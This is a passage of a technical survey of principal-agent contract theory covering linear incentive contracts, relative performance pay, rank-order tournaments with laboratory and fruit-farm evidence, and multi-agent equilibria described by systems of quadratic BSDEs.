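and the principal's payoff is α/(2k). With k = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1, the slope is 1/3 and the payoff is 1/6. She is still free to offer Mirrlees's penalty, but against this agent no contract can earn her more than 1/6.

This is the same answer as in a static problem in which the agent chooses effort once, the noise is normal, and the principal may use only linear contracts, so economists can solve that much easier problem instead. The slope is lower if the agent is more risk averse or the measure is noisier. A higher k also lowers it, because the agent then responds less to a given rise in the slope.

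Holmström credits Michael Harrison with an observation that helps explain the result. An agent who sees the running total and can react to it is able to give the final total almost any probability distribution. Despite seeming to control only the mean, this agent is therefore about as flexible as the agent in the one-period model, who chooses every probability directly.

Profit often comes from several sources, such as higher revenue and lower costs, each with its own account. If the principal sees only the total, the agent will reach any given average total at the lowest cost of effort, by equalising the marginal cost of effort across the accounts. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this case is linear in total profit.

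### What each assumption contributes

In *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, Edmans and Gabaix list four assumptions and note that the model needs all four: exponential utility, a cost of effort measured in money, normal noise and continuous time.

Exponential utility and a cost of effort measured in money remove wealth effects. With wealth effects, an agent who had been lucky early in the year might care less about earning more, and the principal would want to change the terms. The final payment would then depend on when the good results came as well as on how many there were.

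The job must also stay the same over time. Suppose k doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through the year, with r = 2 and σ² = 1. The formula for the slope still applies at each moment, so the best slope is 1/3 in the first half and 1/5 in the second. Pay is then linear in the output of each half but not in the year's total, so an agent who produced most of the year's output before the change would earn more than one who produced the same total mostly after it.

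It is less clear how much the agent's freedom to adjust contributes to making pay linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's many options, which let the agent exploit complicated contracts. Hellwig and Schmidt object that much of the 1987 analysis does not involve manipulation. In the version with separate periods, the principal sees every result and the agent cannot hide anything. Pay is linear in accounts there because the agent chooses the whole probability distribution, which leaves the principal only one way to induce each action, and because every period is the same.

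Hellwig and Schmidt also discuss work by Holger Müller (2000), who divided the job into periods but assumed that each period's result was normally distributed and that the agent chose only its mean. The principal can then use Mirrlees's penalties again and come as close as she likes to the first best. Letting the agent react to past results is therefore not enough to make linear pay optimal. Either the agent must also be unable to commit to an effort for a whole period of normal noise, or each period must have a finite number of possible results.

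Linear pay does not prevent other kinds of gaming. Holmström's lecture discusses the bank Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers hard to sell more products to each customer. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, which a constant commission per account would still have rewarded. When agents can raise the measured result in ways that do not help the principal, Holmström recommends weaker incentives, or none for some jobs.

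### Short periods instead of continuous time

Nobody adjusts effort at every instant, so it matters whether linear pay is still nearly optimal when the agent acts every day or every hour. Hellwig and Schmidt built a series of models with shorter and shorter periods whose limit is the continuous-time model.

In the simplest case, profit rises or falls by √Δ in each period of length Δ, and the probability of a rise is ½ + (a/2)·√Δ, where a is the agent's effort. With 100 periods, profit in each period is +0.1 or −0.1, and an effort of 1/3 raises the probability of a gain from 0.5 to about 0.517. Average profit per period is a·Δ, so average total profit is a, however many periods there are. The variance of total profit is always close to 1 because effort changes the probabilities so little, so in the limit the agent controls the drift but not the variance.

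Hellwig and Schmidt proved that the best contracts in the models with short periods approach the best contract in continuous time. In general, however, these contracts are linear only in accounts. A principal who sees only the running total of profit can still use the accounts, because she can subtract yesterday's total from today's to find out which result occurred. Sometimes she needs only the final total. If the possible profits are −1, 1/e and 1, where e is Euler's number, she can work out from that total how often each one occurred.

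To get pay that is linear in profit, Holmström and Milgrom added two assumptions. The principal sees only total profit at the end, and the agent can secretly destroy some of it before she sees it. The second assumption means pay can never fall as reported profit rises, because the agent would otherwise destroy the excess.

This rules out repeating a non-linear contract many times. Under the earlier payments of 0, 1 and 3 for daily profits of 0, 1 and 2, an agent with five days of profit 1 and no other profit would earn 5 on a total of 5. An agent with two days of profit 2 and no other profit would earn 6 on a total of 4. Hellwig and Schmidt proved that when periods are short enough, some linear contract gives the principal almost as much as the best contract that never lowers pay for higher profit. Linear pay is nearly optimal here because the agent can manipulate the result, which is the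 reason Holmström and Milgrom had in mind.

They also corrected a 1987 argument by Holmstrom and Milgrom that pay is linear in profit if the agent's cost depends only on average total profit. The 1987 analysis assumes that the principal wants an action under which every result is possible, but in the models with separate periods, a principal facing such an agent would never want one.

Frequent decisions do not always lead to linear pay. Hellwig and Schmidt report that Martin Hellwig studied a version in which the size of each profit does not shrink as the periods get shorter. In the limit, profit arrives in occasional jumps, and the best contract is not close to linear. The 1987 result suits a salesperson with many small orders better than one who hopes for a single huge sale.

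### Two agents with correlated luck

Suppose the principal hires two identical agents. Agent i produces xᵢ = aᵢ + εᵢ at a cost of k·aᵢ²/2, and both noises have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The correlation is positive if, for example, both agents sell in the same economy. The principal is risk neutral, and refusing the contract is worth zero. She pays agent 1

s₁ = α·x₁ + γ·x₂ + β,

and agent 2 by the same rule with the results swapped. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the certainty equivalent of a linear contract with several correlated measures. Here it is

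α·a₁ + γ·a₂ + β − k·a₁²/2 − (r/2)·σ²·(α² + γ² + 2ραγ).

Agent 1 gains α from one more unit of effort, at a marginal cost of k·a₁, so the best effort is a₁ = α/k. Agent 2's effort changes agent 1's pay but not agent 1's best effort. Each best-reaction function is therefore flat, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to choose α/k.

Because γ does not affect effort, the principal can set it purely to reduce risk. The expression α² + γ² + 2ραγ is smallest when

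γ = −ρ·α,

which leaves a pay variance of α²σ²(1 − ρ²). If agent 2's result is one unit better than expected, agent 1 was probably lucky too, by about ρ units, and the contract takes that much luck out of agent 1's pay. If ρ is negative, good luck for one agent suggests bad luck for the other, so γ is positive and each agent earns more when the other does well.

The principal sets β so that each agent is just willing to sign. Her payoff per agent is then

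α/k − α²/(2k) − (r/2)·σ²·(1 − ρ²)·α²,

and the best slope is

α = 1/(1 + r·k·σ²·(1 − ρ²)).

Her payoff per agent is α/(2k), as with one agent. The table uses k = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Own slope α | Slope γ on the other's result | Principal's payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.355 | −0.106 | 0.177 |
| 0.6 | 0.439 | −0.263 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | −0.652 | 0.362 |
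| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

When ρ rises from 0 to 0.6, most of the principal's gain comes from lower risk. If she kept the slope on each agent's own result at 1/3 and only added the best slope on the other agent's result, her payoff would rise from 0.167 to 0.207. Lower risk also makes stronger incentives worthwhile, which adds the remaining 0.012. With perfectly correlated noise, the difference between the two results contains no noise, and she reaches the first best.

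The same rule is best for both agents. The terms offered to one do not affect the other's effort, so the principal faces two separate but identical problems with a single solution. If ρ is 0.6 and she gives one agent a slope of 0.539 and the other 0.339, and sets the rest of each contract optimally, her average payoff falls from 0.219 to 0.208. Agents with different costs would need different slopes. With many agents facing a common shock, the principal could estimate the shock from everyone's results.

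The flat reactions depend on linear pay and two other assumptions. Each agent's cost depends only on that agent's own effort, and neither agent cares about the other's result except through pay. Agents who also care about winning may respond to each other.

Koo, Shim and Sung (2008), in *Optimal Multi-Agent Performance Measures for Team Contracts*, extended the continuous-time model to many agents with correlated results. They proved that the best contract for each agent is linear in all the agents' results, so the principal in the example loses nothing by considering only linear pay. They also allowed for a risk-averse principal, who may want to pass some of her own risk to the agents. In one of their examples, team contracts sometimes give weaker incentives than separate contracts would.

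Comparing agents also gives them a reason to collude. Holmström mentions this risk and the harm to cooperation. In the example with ρ = 0.6, one more unit of output by agent 1 raises agent 1's pay by 0.439 but lowers agent 2's by 0.263. If the agents could trust each other to reduce effort, each would choose 0.175 instead of 0.439 and both would be better off, but the principal's payoff per agent would drop from 0.219 to 0.002. Under separate contracts, where neither agent's pay depends on the other's result, they would gain nothing from such a deal.

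## Pay by relative output: prizes, laboratory contests and a fruit farm

The linear contract for two agents with correlated luck requires the principal to measure how much each agent produced, but sometimes she can tell only who produced more. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied tournaments, which require only this ranking. The agent with the higher output receives a large fixed prize and the other a smaller one, whatever the margin. A tournament is usually a common contract, because the same prizes are open to everyone.

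A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills improve that much in a day. Lazear and Rosen argue that the president's salary is a prize, which gives managers a reason to work hard while they are still in junior jobs.

### How hard two contestants work

Suppose two identical, risk-neutral agents each produce xᵢ = aᵢ + εᵢ. The winner gets W₁, the loser gets W₂, and D = W₁ − W₂ is the prize gap. Agent 1 wins if ε₂ − ε₁ is less than a₁ − a₂. If G(d) is the probability that the noise difference ε₂ − ε₁ is below d, agent 1's expected payoff is

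W₂ + D·G(a₁ − a₂) − c(a₁).

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate g(a₁ − a₂), where g is the density of the noise difference. Agent 1's best reaction, if it is not zero, therefore satisfies

c′(a₁) = D·g(a₁ − a₂).

Since g is symmetric, the same expression appears on the right of agent 2's condition. The agents' marginal costs must then be equal, and so must their efforts. In equilibrium,

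c′(a) = D·g(0).

The density at zero measures how often the contest is close enough for a little extra effort to change the winner. Each agent wins half the time and luck alone decides who gets the larger prize, but an agent who slacked would win less often. Effort depends on the prizes only through the gap between them, and their level matters only for whether the agents take part.

If each agent's noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the other's, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). With a cost of a²/2, equilibrium effort is

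a = D/(2σ√π).

If a unit of output is worth 1, efficient effort is 1, which requires a prize gap of 2σ√π, or about 3.54 when σ = 1. Noisier results require a larger gap because extra effort then raises the chance of winning by less.

The principal can set the average prize at ½, which just covers the cost of effort. With σ = 1, the winner then gets 2.27, the loser pays 1.27, and the principal nets ½ per agent, as in the first best. Lazear and Rosen assume instead that employers compete for workers until they make no profit, which changes the prizes to 2.77 and −0.77. Each agent in effect receives the expected output of 1 and stakes 1.77 on a fair bet against the other.

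In both versions the loser owes money, which limited liability forbids. If the loser must get at least zero, each dollar added to the winner's prize costs the principal 50 cents per agent and raises each agent's output by only 0.28, so she would do better to offer no prize. Raising the winner's prize is worth its cost only if σ is below about 0.56.

An agent can also compete against a fixed target. When σ = 1, a bonus of 2.51 for any output above 1 is enough to induce an effort of 1, because the rival's luck no longer matters. Lazear and Rosen show that risk-neutral agents do equally well under a target, a tournament or a payment per unit, if the principal chooses the terms correctly. The choice between them then depends on what is cheapest to measure.

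### Why a contest needs some luck

The condition c′(a) = D·g(0) rules out gains from small changes in effort, but an agent might still gain from a large one. If σ is only 0.25, the formula gives a prize gap of 0.886 for an effort of 1. When both agents work at 1, each wins half the time and nets 0.443 − 0.5 = −0.057 on top of the losing prize. An agent who makes no effort while the other works at 1 wins about once in 430 contests and nets 0.002 on top of the losing prize. That is the better choice, so (1, 1) is not an equilibrium.

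There is no other equilibrium in definite efforts either. The two conditions require equal efforts, and the only equal efforts that satisfy them are 1 and 1. Both agents quitting is not an equilibrium, because the best response to a rival who has quit is an effort of about 0.45. In any equilibrium, the agents would have to randomise. An effort of 1 becomes an equilibrium in this example once σ reaches about 0.29. Lazear and Rosen make the general point in a footnote: "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

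When σ = 0.25, the principal can restore an equilibrium by offering a smaller prize gap. If the gap is 0.7, both agents choose an effort of 0.79, and the surplus per agent is 0.478 instead of 0.5.

### Prizes against separate contracts

If the agents are risk-averse, the principal must also consider how much risk the prizes create. A tournament exposes each agent to the rival's luck, but it removes the risk from luck they share, because a shock that adds the same amount to both outputs cannot change who wins.

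Take the risk-averse agents from the Holmström-Milgrom example, with r = 2, k = 1 and σ = 1, but let each choose a single effort for the whole job. For agents with constant absolute risk aversion, the equilibrium effort becomes

a = (2/r)·g(0)·tanh(r·D/2),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. When the agents' luck is independent, no prize gap can raise effort above 0.28. The prizes also cost the principal a risk premium of (1/r)·ln cosh(r·D/2) per agent. The table gives her payoff per agent under the best prizes and under the best linear contracts. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from a shock common to both agents.

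| Correlation ρ | Linear pay on own result only | Prizes by rank | Linear pay on both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.362 |

Prizes do better than separate linear contracts once ρ exceeds about 0.74. They always do worse than linear pay based on both agents' results, which uses the size of the difference between the agents as well as its sign.

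*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) proves a more general version of this comparison. In the model, a risk-neutral principal employs any number of identical risk-averse agents, and each agent's output is the sum of a personal result and a common shock. The principal may use any separate contracts, not just linear ones. The paper assumes that an agent's utility from money has upper and lower limits, which excludes Mirrlees's extreme penalties.

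They first show that without a common shock, separate contracts beat any tournament that induces effort. For each level of output, the principal can work out the average utility an agent would have got from the tournament, and pay a sum worth exactly that much utility. Agents have the same reason to work as in the tournament, but no longer bear the risk of their rivals' luck. Since they dislike risk, the principal can give them the same utility for less money.

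If the common shock is large enough, the tournament does better than separate contracts. An agent's output then gives almost no information about that agent's effort, so the best separate contract is a flat wage for no effort. The tournament works as well as before because the shock cancels out of the ranking. The principal can choose the best prizes without knowing how the shock is distributed.

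Green and Stokey's third result is that, whatever the size of the common shock, a tournament with enough agents gives the principal nearly the payoff she would get if she could observe the shock directly. Suppose she rewards the top tenth of her sales force, and personal luck is normally distributed. With 100 salespeople, the result needed to reach the top tenth, net of the common shock, varies from year to year by about 0.17 standard deviations of personal luck. With 10,000 it varies by about 0.017. In a very large group the prize is therefore like a bonus for reaching a target that moves only with the common shock. With enough different prizes, the principal can approximate any separate contract she would have written if she had seen the shock.

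Without a common shock, prizes can be better than a piece rate, which is linear pay on the agent's own output, if the agent's attitude to risk depends on wealth. Lazear and Rosen calculated examples for workers who become less cautious as they get richer. A worker with 100 of other income prefers prizes when the variance of the noise is 1 or less, while a worker with 25 prefers the piece rate even at a variance of 0.2. Prizes rule out the very low incomes that a piece rate allows, but half the time they leave the worker with the lower prize, which hurts a poorer worker more. Where workers prefer prizes in these examples, prizes raise their expected utility by less than 0.01%.

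### When identical contestants should get different prizes

In the risk-neutral model, a principal gains nothing by offering identical agents different prizes. Giving each agent the same gap between the winning and losing prizes already induces the efficient efforts, and she can collect the whole surplus by adjusting the level of the prizes. If she gave the agents different gaps, their efforts would differ, and at least one would work too much or too little.

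If the principal knows how the agents differ, it can adjust their scores to make the contest even. Suppose one agent has lower costs, so that the efficient efforts are 1.5 and 1. With the same prizes and no adjustment, the contest would favour that agent. If the principal adds 0.5 to the weaker agent's score, the contest is even when both choose their efficient efforts, and the usual prize gap gives both the right incentive, provided there is enough noise. Lazear and Rosen call this handicapping. The agents still compete for the same prizes, but the rule for winning depends on who they are. The principal cannot handicap the contest this way when only the agents know their own abilities, and Lazear and Rosen show that weaker workers then try to join the stronger workers' contest instead of their own.

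Unequal prizes can help when each contestant has a hidden ability. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2016), in *Discrimination in a model of contests with incomplete information about ability*, model a principal who wants the best innovation. Contestant i produces an innovation of quality θᵢ + eᵢ, where θᵢ is ability and eᵢ is effort. Abilities come from the same distribution F between 0 and 1, and each contestant sees only their own. A referee can tell which innovation is best but cannot measure its quality, so the principal can pay only the winner.

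Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 1 and F(θ) = θ², so high abilities are more common than low ones. Raising quality a little is worth the effort only where rivals of similar ability are common. Contestants with an ability below ½ make no effort, and those above it choose a quality of θ² + ¼, with an effort of (θ − ½)². The most able contestant, with θ = 1, exerts an effort of only ¼.

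Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein show that the principal can sometimes raise expected effort by promising one of two contestants a larger prize, even when the two are identical beforehand. The favoured contestant makes no effort at low abilities, and effort jumps to a substantial level once ability passes a threshold. The principal gains if low abilities are rare enough, high abilities are increasingly common, and she values quality highly. These conditions are sufficient, and the proof covers only two contestants. They also report that Fu and colleagues (2012) found a uniform prize to be best in a research race with no hidden abilities and a fixed budget for the principal.

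### A contest in the laboratory

The equilibrium condition makes a precise prediction, but it is hard to test in a firm because outsiders cannot see the workers' efforts. In *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) avoided this problem by having students choose a number in place of effort. Preuß, Schweda and Worch describe the design in seminar slides on the paper. The 225 participants were economics students at New York University. In each tournament, paired students chose numbers from 0 to 100 and looked up the cost of each number in a table. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the student with the higher total won the larger prize. There were ten experiments, nine with 12 rounds and one with 25. The instructions used neutral words, and the analysis used the choices from the last round.

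If the random numbers are spread evenly between −b and b, the density of their difference at zero is 1/(2b). With a cost of e²/c, the Lazear-Rosen condition becomes 2e/c = D/(2b), so the predicted choice is

e = D·c/(4b).

Average choices in the tournaments between identical students were close to this prediction. They stayed close when Bull and colleagues changed the prizes and other terms without changing the predicted number, and when they told students more about the results. The average was also about the same under a piece rate designed to induce the same effort.

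Individual choices, however, varied widely around the average, and their variance under the piece rate was less than a third of that in any tournament. Even when average effort is efficient, this variation wastes s²/2 per agent, where s is the standard deviation of effort and the cost of effort a is a²/2.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a student on a piece rate does not have to think about anyone else, while in a tournament a wrong guess about the rival can change the best choice a great deal. Suppose the noise runs from −40 to 40, choosing e costs e²/10,000 and the prize gap is 0.64. In equilibrium both students choose 40, but a student who expects the rival to choose 60 should choose only 20, and one who expects 80 should choose zero. Follow-up experiments gave this explanation some support. Students' expectations that a rival would stray from equilibrium affected the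 spread, while extra information did not reduce it significantly. Preuß and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the long cost table and the wide range of the noise, and note that the paper reports no check that the students had understood the rules.

The theory did worse when the contestants were unequal. In one experiment, one student in each pair had costs twice as high as the other's and, in equilibrium, would have chosen half the rival's number. Both kinds of student chose much higher numbers than predicted. The Nash equilibrium predicted average behaviour well in contests between equals, but it predicted individual choices and uneven contests poorly.

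### Fruit pickers who knew each other

Unlike the students, colleagues have to go on working together after a contest. Prizes, like linear pay based on both results, give them a shared interest in working less. If both contestants in the example with σ = 1 stopped working, each would still win half the time and save an effort cost of ½.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used a change in how a British fruit farm paid its pickers to test whether workers act on this interest. At first the farm paid a rate per kilo that fell as the average productivity of the workers on a field rose, so a fast picker lowered everyone else's pay. Halfway through the season, the farm switched to piece rates that did not depend on the group's average. Bandiera and colleagues had records of how much the same workers picked under both schemes.

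If n workers pick y₁, …, yₙ kilos an hour, with average ȳ, and the rate per kilo is w/ȳ, worker i earns w·yᵢ/ȳ an hour. The workers are again dividing a shared pool, here n·w an hour. Like a tournament, the scheme protects workers against common shocks, because if the fruit is sparse, everyone picks less and the rate per kilo rises.

Selfish workers should behave almost identically under the two schemes. Suppose picking costs each worker k·y²/2 an hour. When all the workers pick y kilos, one more kilo adds

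(w/y)·(n − 1)/n

to a worker's hourly pay. The fraction (n − 1)/n appears because a worker's own picking raises the average a little. In a Nash equilibrium, then, y² = (w/k)·(n − 1)/n. Under a fixed piece rate that leaves average hourly pay at w, it is y² = w/k. With 40 workers on a field, the switch should raise productivity by about 1.3%.

Productivity was in fact at least 50% higher for the average worker under piece rates. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the pickers had been taking partial account of the harm their effort did to others. The rise was too large for selfish workers in a Nash equilibrium, but too small for workers who cared about their colleagues' pay as much as their own. Such workers would have picked as little as possible under the relative scheme, because total pay was fixed. The simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the pickers cared about others. If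 each worker values a dollar of a colleague's pay at π dollars, the gain from picking more is multiplied by 1 − π, since every dollar one worker gains comes out of the others' pay. With 40 workers, a 50% rise in productivity corresponds to a π of about 0.54.

The farm changed everyone's pay at about the same time, so a rise in productivity afterwards could be due to better fruit or more practice rather than the new scheme. The evidence about friendships is harder to explain this way. Bandiera and colleagues asked workers who their friends on the farm were, and found that workers picked less alongside friends under relative pay, while friends made no difference to productivity under piece rates. A picker who slowed down just to chat would have done so under both schemes.

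Workers also held back only when they could watch one another. They did so when picking a fruit that grew on low plants, where they could see what their neighbours were doing, but not when picking one that grew on tall, dense bushes that blocked their view. Bandiera and colleagues take this as evidence against pure altruism, because a worker who simply cared about friends' earnings would have held back behind the bushes too. The pattern fits better with an informal agreement, in which each worker slows down as long as the others do and can see who speeds up. Such an agreement is not a Nash equilibrium of a single day's picking, but it can last among people who meet in the same fields day after day.

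## Two competing managers: from best reactions to equilibrium

The fruit pickers held back to spare their colleagues. Elie and Possamaï (preprint 2016, journal version 2019) study managers with the opposite attitude, who enjoy beating their colleagues apart from any pay it brings. These managers compare results, whereas earlier theory on comparisons at work was mostly about envy, in which a worker dislikes earning less than a colleague in a similar job. Nearly all of that theory found that envy harms the firm.

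### Help, harm and the competition index

Each of N agents runs one project for a fixed period. As in the Holmström-Milgrom model, the running total of each project follows a Brownian motion, and effort sets its drift. An agent can also work to help or damage the other agents' projects. The principal sees how every project develops but not who did what. At the end she pays agent i ξᵢ, which may depend on the whole history of all the projects.

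Agent i has exponential utility over the sum

ξᵢ + γᵢ·(Xᵢ − X̄₋ᵢ) − total cost of agent i's effort,

where Xᵢ is the final result of agent i's project and X̄₋ᵢ is the average final result of the others. The number γᵢ is the competition index, the weight the agent puts on outperforming the others. An agent with an index of 0.5 values a lead of 1 as much as a payment of 0.5. In a firm of eleven, this agent also loses the equivalent of 0.05 whenever any one colleague's result rises by 1.

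A simplified version of Elie and Possamaï's example has two managers, each with their own project. Manager i puts effort uᵢ into their own project and hᵢ into the other's, where a negative hᵢ damages the other's project. Project 1 has drift u₁ + h₂, and project 2 has drift u₂ + h₁. These efforts cost manager i (uᵢ² + hᵢ²)/2. The job lasts one year, the projects have independent noise with variance 1, and both managers have risk aversion r = 2.

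### How one manager responds

Suppose manager 2 has chosen a plan, a rule that sets effort at each moment based on how the projects have gone so far. Manager 1 knows the plan but cannot see manager 2's effort. To find the best response, manager 1 has to know how much the final payoff depends on each project, and that can change during the year.

A small example without effort or risk aversion shows how to compute the sensitivity z, the amount by which the contract's value changes when the project moves by one unit. A project goes up or down by 1 in each half of the year, with equal probability, and its manager earns 4 if it goes up twice and nothing otherwise. The contract is worth 1 at the start, 2 after one rise and 0 after one fall. The sensitivity is therefore 1 at the start, 2 after a rise and 0 after a fall. A manager who could influence the project would work hardest after a rise and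 not at all after a fall.

A backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE) does the same calculation in continuous time. The contract fixes the final value, and solving the equation means finding the earlier values Yₜ and the sensitivities Zₜ together. For manager 1, Yₜ is the certainty equivalent of everything still to come, and the equation is

Yₜ = ξ₁ + γ₁·(X₁ − X₂) − ∫ Z·dX + ∫ G(Z) ds,

where X₁ and X₂ are the final results and both integrals run from t to the end of the year. Z has one component for each project. The function G is

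G(z) = max [ drift × z − cost ] − (r/2)·σ²·|z|²,

where the maximum runs over manager 1's own efforts, and "drift × z" means each project's drift times manager 1's sensitivity to that project, added up. The last term is the price of risk.

The maximum is where marginal cost equals z, because a brief increase in effort raises the project's total, and each unit of that rise is worth z to the manager. In the example, u₁ equals manager 1's sensitivity to project 1, and h₁ equals manager 1's sensitivity to project 2. If h₁ is negative, manager 1 damages the rival's project.

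With one agent and no competition index, solving this equation for the total payment gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula. The value of a contract to an agent working alone, −ln E[exp(−S(B))], also solves this one-agent equation. When there is a single equation like this, taking exponentials turns the problem into an ordinary average.

Linear pay is the easiest case. If manager 1 earns α per unit of project 1 and δ per unit of project 2, the sensitivities are

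z₁₁ = α + γ₁ and z₁₂ = δ − γ₁

throughout the year, where the first subscript stands for the manager and the second for the project. Manager 1 leaves project 2 alone only if δ equals γ₁.

With a fixed wage, α and δ are both zero. A manager with an index of 0.5 then puts 0.5 into their own project and does 0.5 of damage to the other. If only manager 1 is competitive, project 1 gains 0.5 on average and project 2 loses 0.5. If both managers have an index of 0.5, each project's drift is zero because the damage cancels the effort. Each manager bears an effort cost of 0.25 and a risk cost of 0.5, so neither would accept a wage below 0.75 if refusing is worth nothing.

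### When both respond at once

In a Nash equilibrium, manager 2's plan must also be a best response to manager 1's. At each moment, each manager's best effort may depend on the other's, so the two may have to be solved for together. Elie and Possamaï assume that for every set of sensitivities, at least one set of efforts solves all the agents' maximisations together. Their typical case is a drift that is linear in the efforts, as in the example. One manager's work then adds the same amount to the project whatever the other does, so it does not change the other's marginal gain. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (2020) makes a similar simplification by having each agent control their own output independently of the others.

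Efforts do interact if they reinforce each other. Suppose two managers share one project with a drift of

a₁ + a₂ + θ·a₁·a₂,

where θ measures how much each one's work helps the other's. If both have the same sensitivity z to the project and effort a costs k·a²/2, manager 1's best reaction is

a₁ = z·(1 + θ·a₂)/k.

Manager 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. Setting the efforts equal gives

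a = z/(k − θ·z).

The table uses k = 1 and z = 0.5.

| θ | Best reaction to a colleague's effort a | Equilibrium effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.5a | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.75a | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 + 0.95a | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 + a | None |

When θ is 2, each manager wants to exert half a unit more effort than the other, so no pair of efforts can satisfy both. If efforts were capped at 3, both managers would choose 3, which would be an equilibrium. Elie and Possamaï assume that the marginal effect of effort on a project is bounded, which excludes the product term unless efforts are capped.

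Even when the drift is linear, one manager's effort can change another's sensitivity. *Universal existence and generic uniqueness for quadratic BSDE systems* (Wang, 2026) studies two players whose efforts, u₁ and u₂, add up to the drift of a shared total. Suppose both are risk neutral, effort u costs u²/2, the noise has variance 1 over the year, and each player earns a bonus of 1 if the total ends at 2 or more. Wang's equations then give the following results.

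| Who works | Effort of each worker at the start | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2.3% |
| One player, while the other stays idle | 0.09 | 6.0% |
| Both, in equilibrium | 0.24 | 17.9% |

A colleague's work brings the target closer, so a manager's extra effort is more likely to decide whether the target is met. A manager's best effort would be the same whatever effort the colleague chose if pay were linear in the total and the colleague's effort did not depend on results.

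### From equations to equilibria

To find an equilibrium, one therefore has to solve all the agents' BSDEs together. For the two competing managers, manager 1's function G becomes

½(z₁₁² + z₁₂²) + z₁₁z₂₁ + z₁₂z₂₂ − (r/2)·σ²·(z₁₁² + z₁₂²),

and manager 2's is the same with the roles swapped. The first term is manager 1's gain from their own efforts, net of cost. The products z₁₁z₂₁ and z₁₂z₂₂ are the gains or losses from manager 2's efforts on the two projects. For two managers with an index of 0.5 and fixed wages, the whole expression is 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.75, as before. Because it contains squares and products of sensitivities, mathematicians call the result a system of quadratic BSDEs.

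Theorem 4.1 in Elie and Possamaï shows that solutions of this system correspond one-to-one with Nash equilibria. At every moment in equilibrium, each agent's effort maximises drift × z − cost, given the others' efforts. If the circular conditions on efforts have several solutions for the same sensitivities, the theorem assumes that one has already been chosen.

The theorem covers only solutions of the equations and equilibria of the game that satisfy certain bounds. For a solution, the expected total of the squared sensitivities over the time remaining must stay below a fixed bound, at every moment and after any history. For an equilibrium, there must be a power p greater than 1 for which the expected value of (final utility ÷ current expected utility)ᵖ also stays below a fixed bound. Conditions like these exclude plans like a gambler's repeated doubling of the stakes, which can look fair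 at every step without being fair overall.

The proof follows each agent's expected utility through time, net of the cost of effort already spent. This quantity has no trend under the agent's best effort and can only trend downwards under any other. Starting from an equilibrium, Elie and Possamaï use this fact to read off each agent's sensitivities and show that they solve the system. Conversely, they start from a solution, define the efforts from its sensitivities, and show that no agent can gain by departing from those efforts.

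Hernández-Santibáñez later extended this approach, under weaker assumptions, to projects that can also jump suddenly and to agents who influence how often they jump.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

The theorem reduces finding an equilibrium to solving a system of BSDEs, but the system may have no solution. Magdalena Kobylanski showed in 2000 that a single quadratic BSDE with a bounded final value has exactly one solution. In 2011 Christoph Frei and Gonçalo dos Reis showed, in a paper on investors who interact in a financial market, that this does not always hold for systems.

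Their counterexample needs only two quantities, A and B. A is a fair bet that ends at a bounded value, say +c or −c. B ends at zero and, until then, gains at a rate equal to the square of A's sensitivity plus half the square of its own. The starting value of B must then be

ln E[exp(V)],

where V is the total of A's squared sensitivity over the whole period. If the bet settles as soon as A first reaches +c or −c, B starts at 1.86 when c = 1 and at 4.19 when c = 1.1. Once c reaches about 1.11, the expectation is infinite and the system has no solution, although A never leaves the range from −c to c. *Systems of quadratic BSDEs with unbounded terminal data* (2026) traces the difficulty to interaction among the sensitivities, which nothing in the problem keeps within bounds.

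This system could not describe Elie and Possamaï's managers. In their model, every term through which manager 2 affects manager 1's value contains one of manager 1's own sensitivities, so a manager whose payoff did not depend on any project would gain nothing from a colleague's work. In this system, B gains from A's sensitivity even when its own is zero. The counterexample therefore shows that no general theorem can guarantee an equilibrium, but it does not show that any particular contract lacks one.

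Elie and Possamaï avoid the question by admitting only contracts that have an equilibrium. This is reasonable for the contracts the principal wants to use, but it excludes some under which agents would still work. In the Lazear-Rosen contest with very little luck, for example, no pair of definite efforts is an equilibrium, but contestants who randomised their effort would still do some work.

For linear contracts, it is easy to check by hand that an equilibrium exists. Constant sensitivities solve the system, and each agent's value changes at a constant rate in addition to its share of the projects' movements. Later results cover other contracts, each under its own restrictions.

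Luo and Saigal (2017), in *A Note on the Multi-Agent Contracts in Continuous Time*, object that Elie and Possamaï assume an equilibrium exists. They give conditions under which one does exist at a single moment, for given sensitivities and pay. Each agent's output and payoff must be concave in everyone's efforts, which excludes the product term above, and the cost of effort must become prohibitive at high levels. They then apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that there are efforts at which each agent is reacting optimally to the others.

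One step of their proof does not hold in general. They argue that no agent would ever choose effort that costs more than current pay, because stopping work would avoid the loss. But effort also raises the agent's future payoff. An agent who earns 1 per unit of time, has an effort cost of a²/2 and has a sensitivity of 2 to output will choose an effort of 2 and lose 1 per unit of time. The theorem holds if each agent's effort has an upper limit. Even then, it resolves only how the agents' efforts depend on each other at given sensitivities, and the sensitivities themselves still have to come from the joint system.

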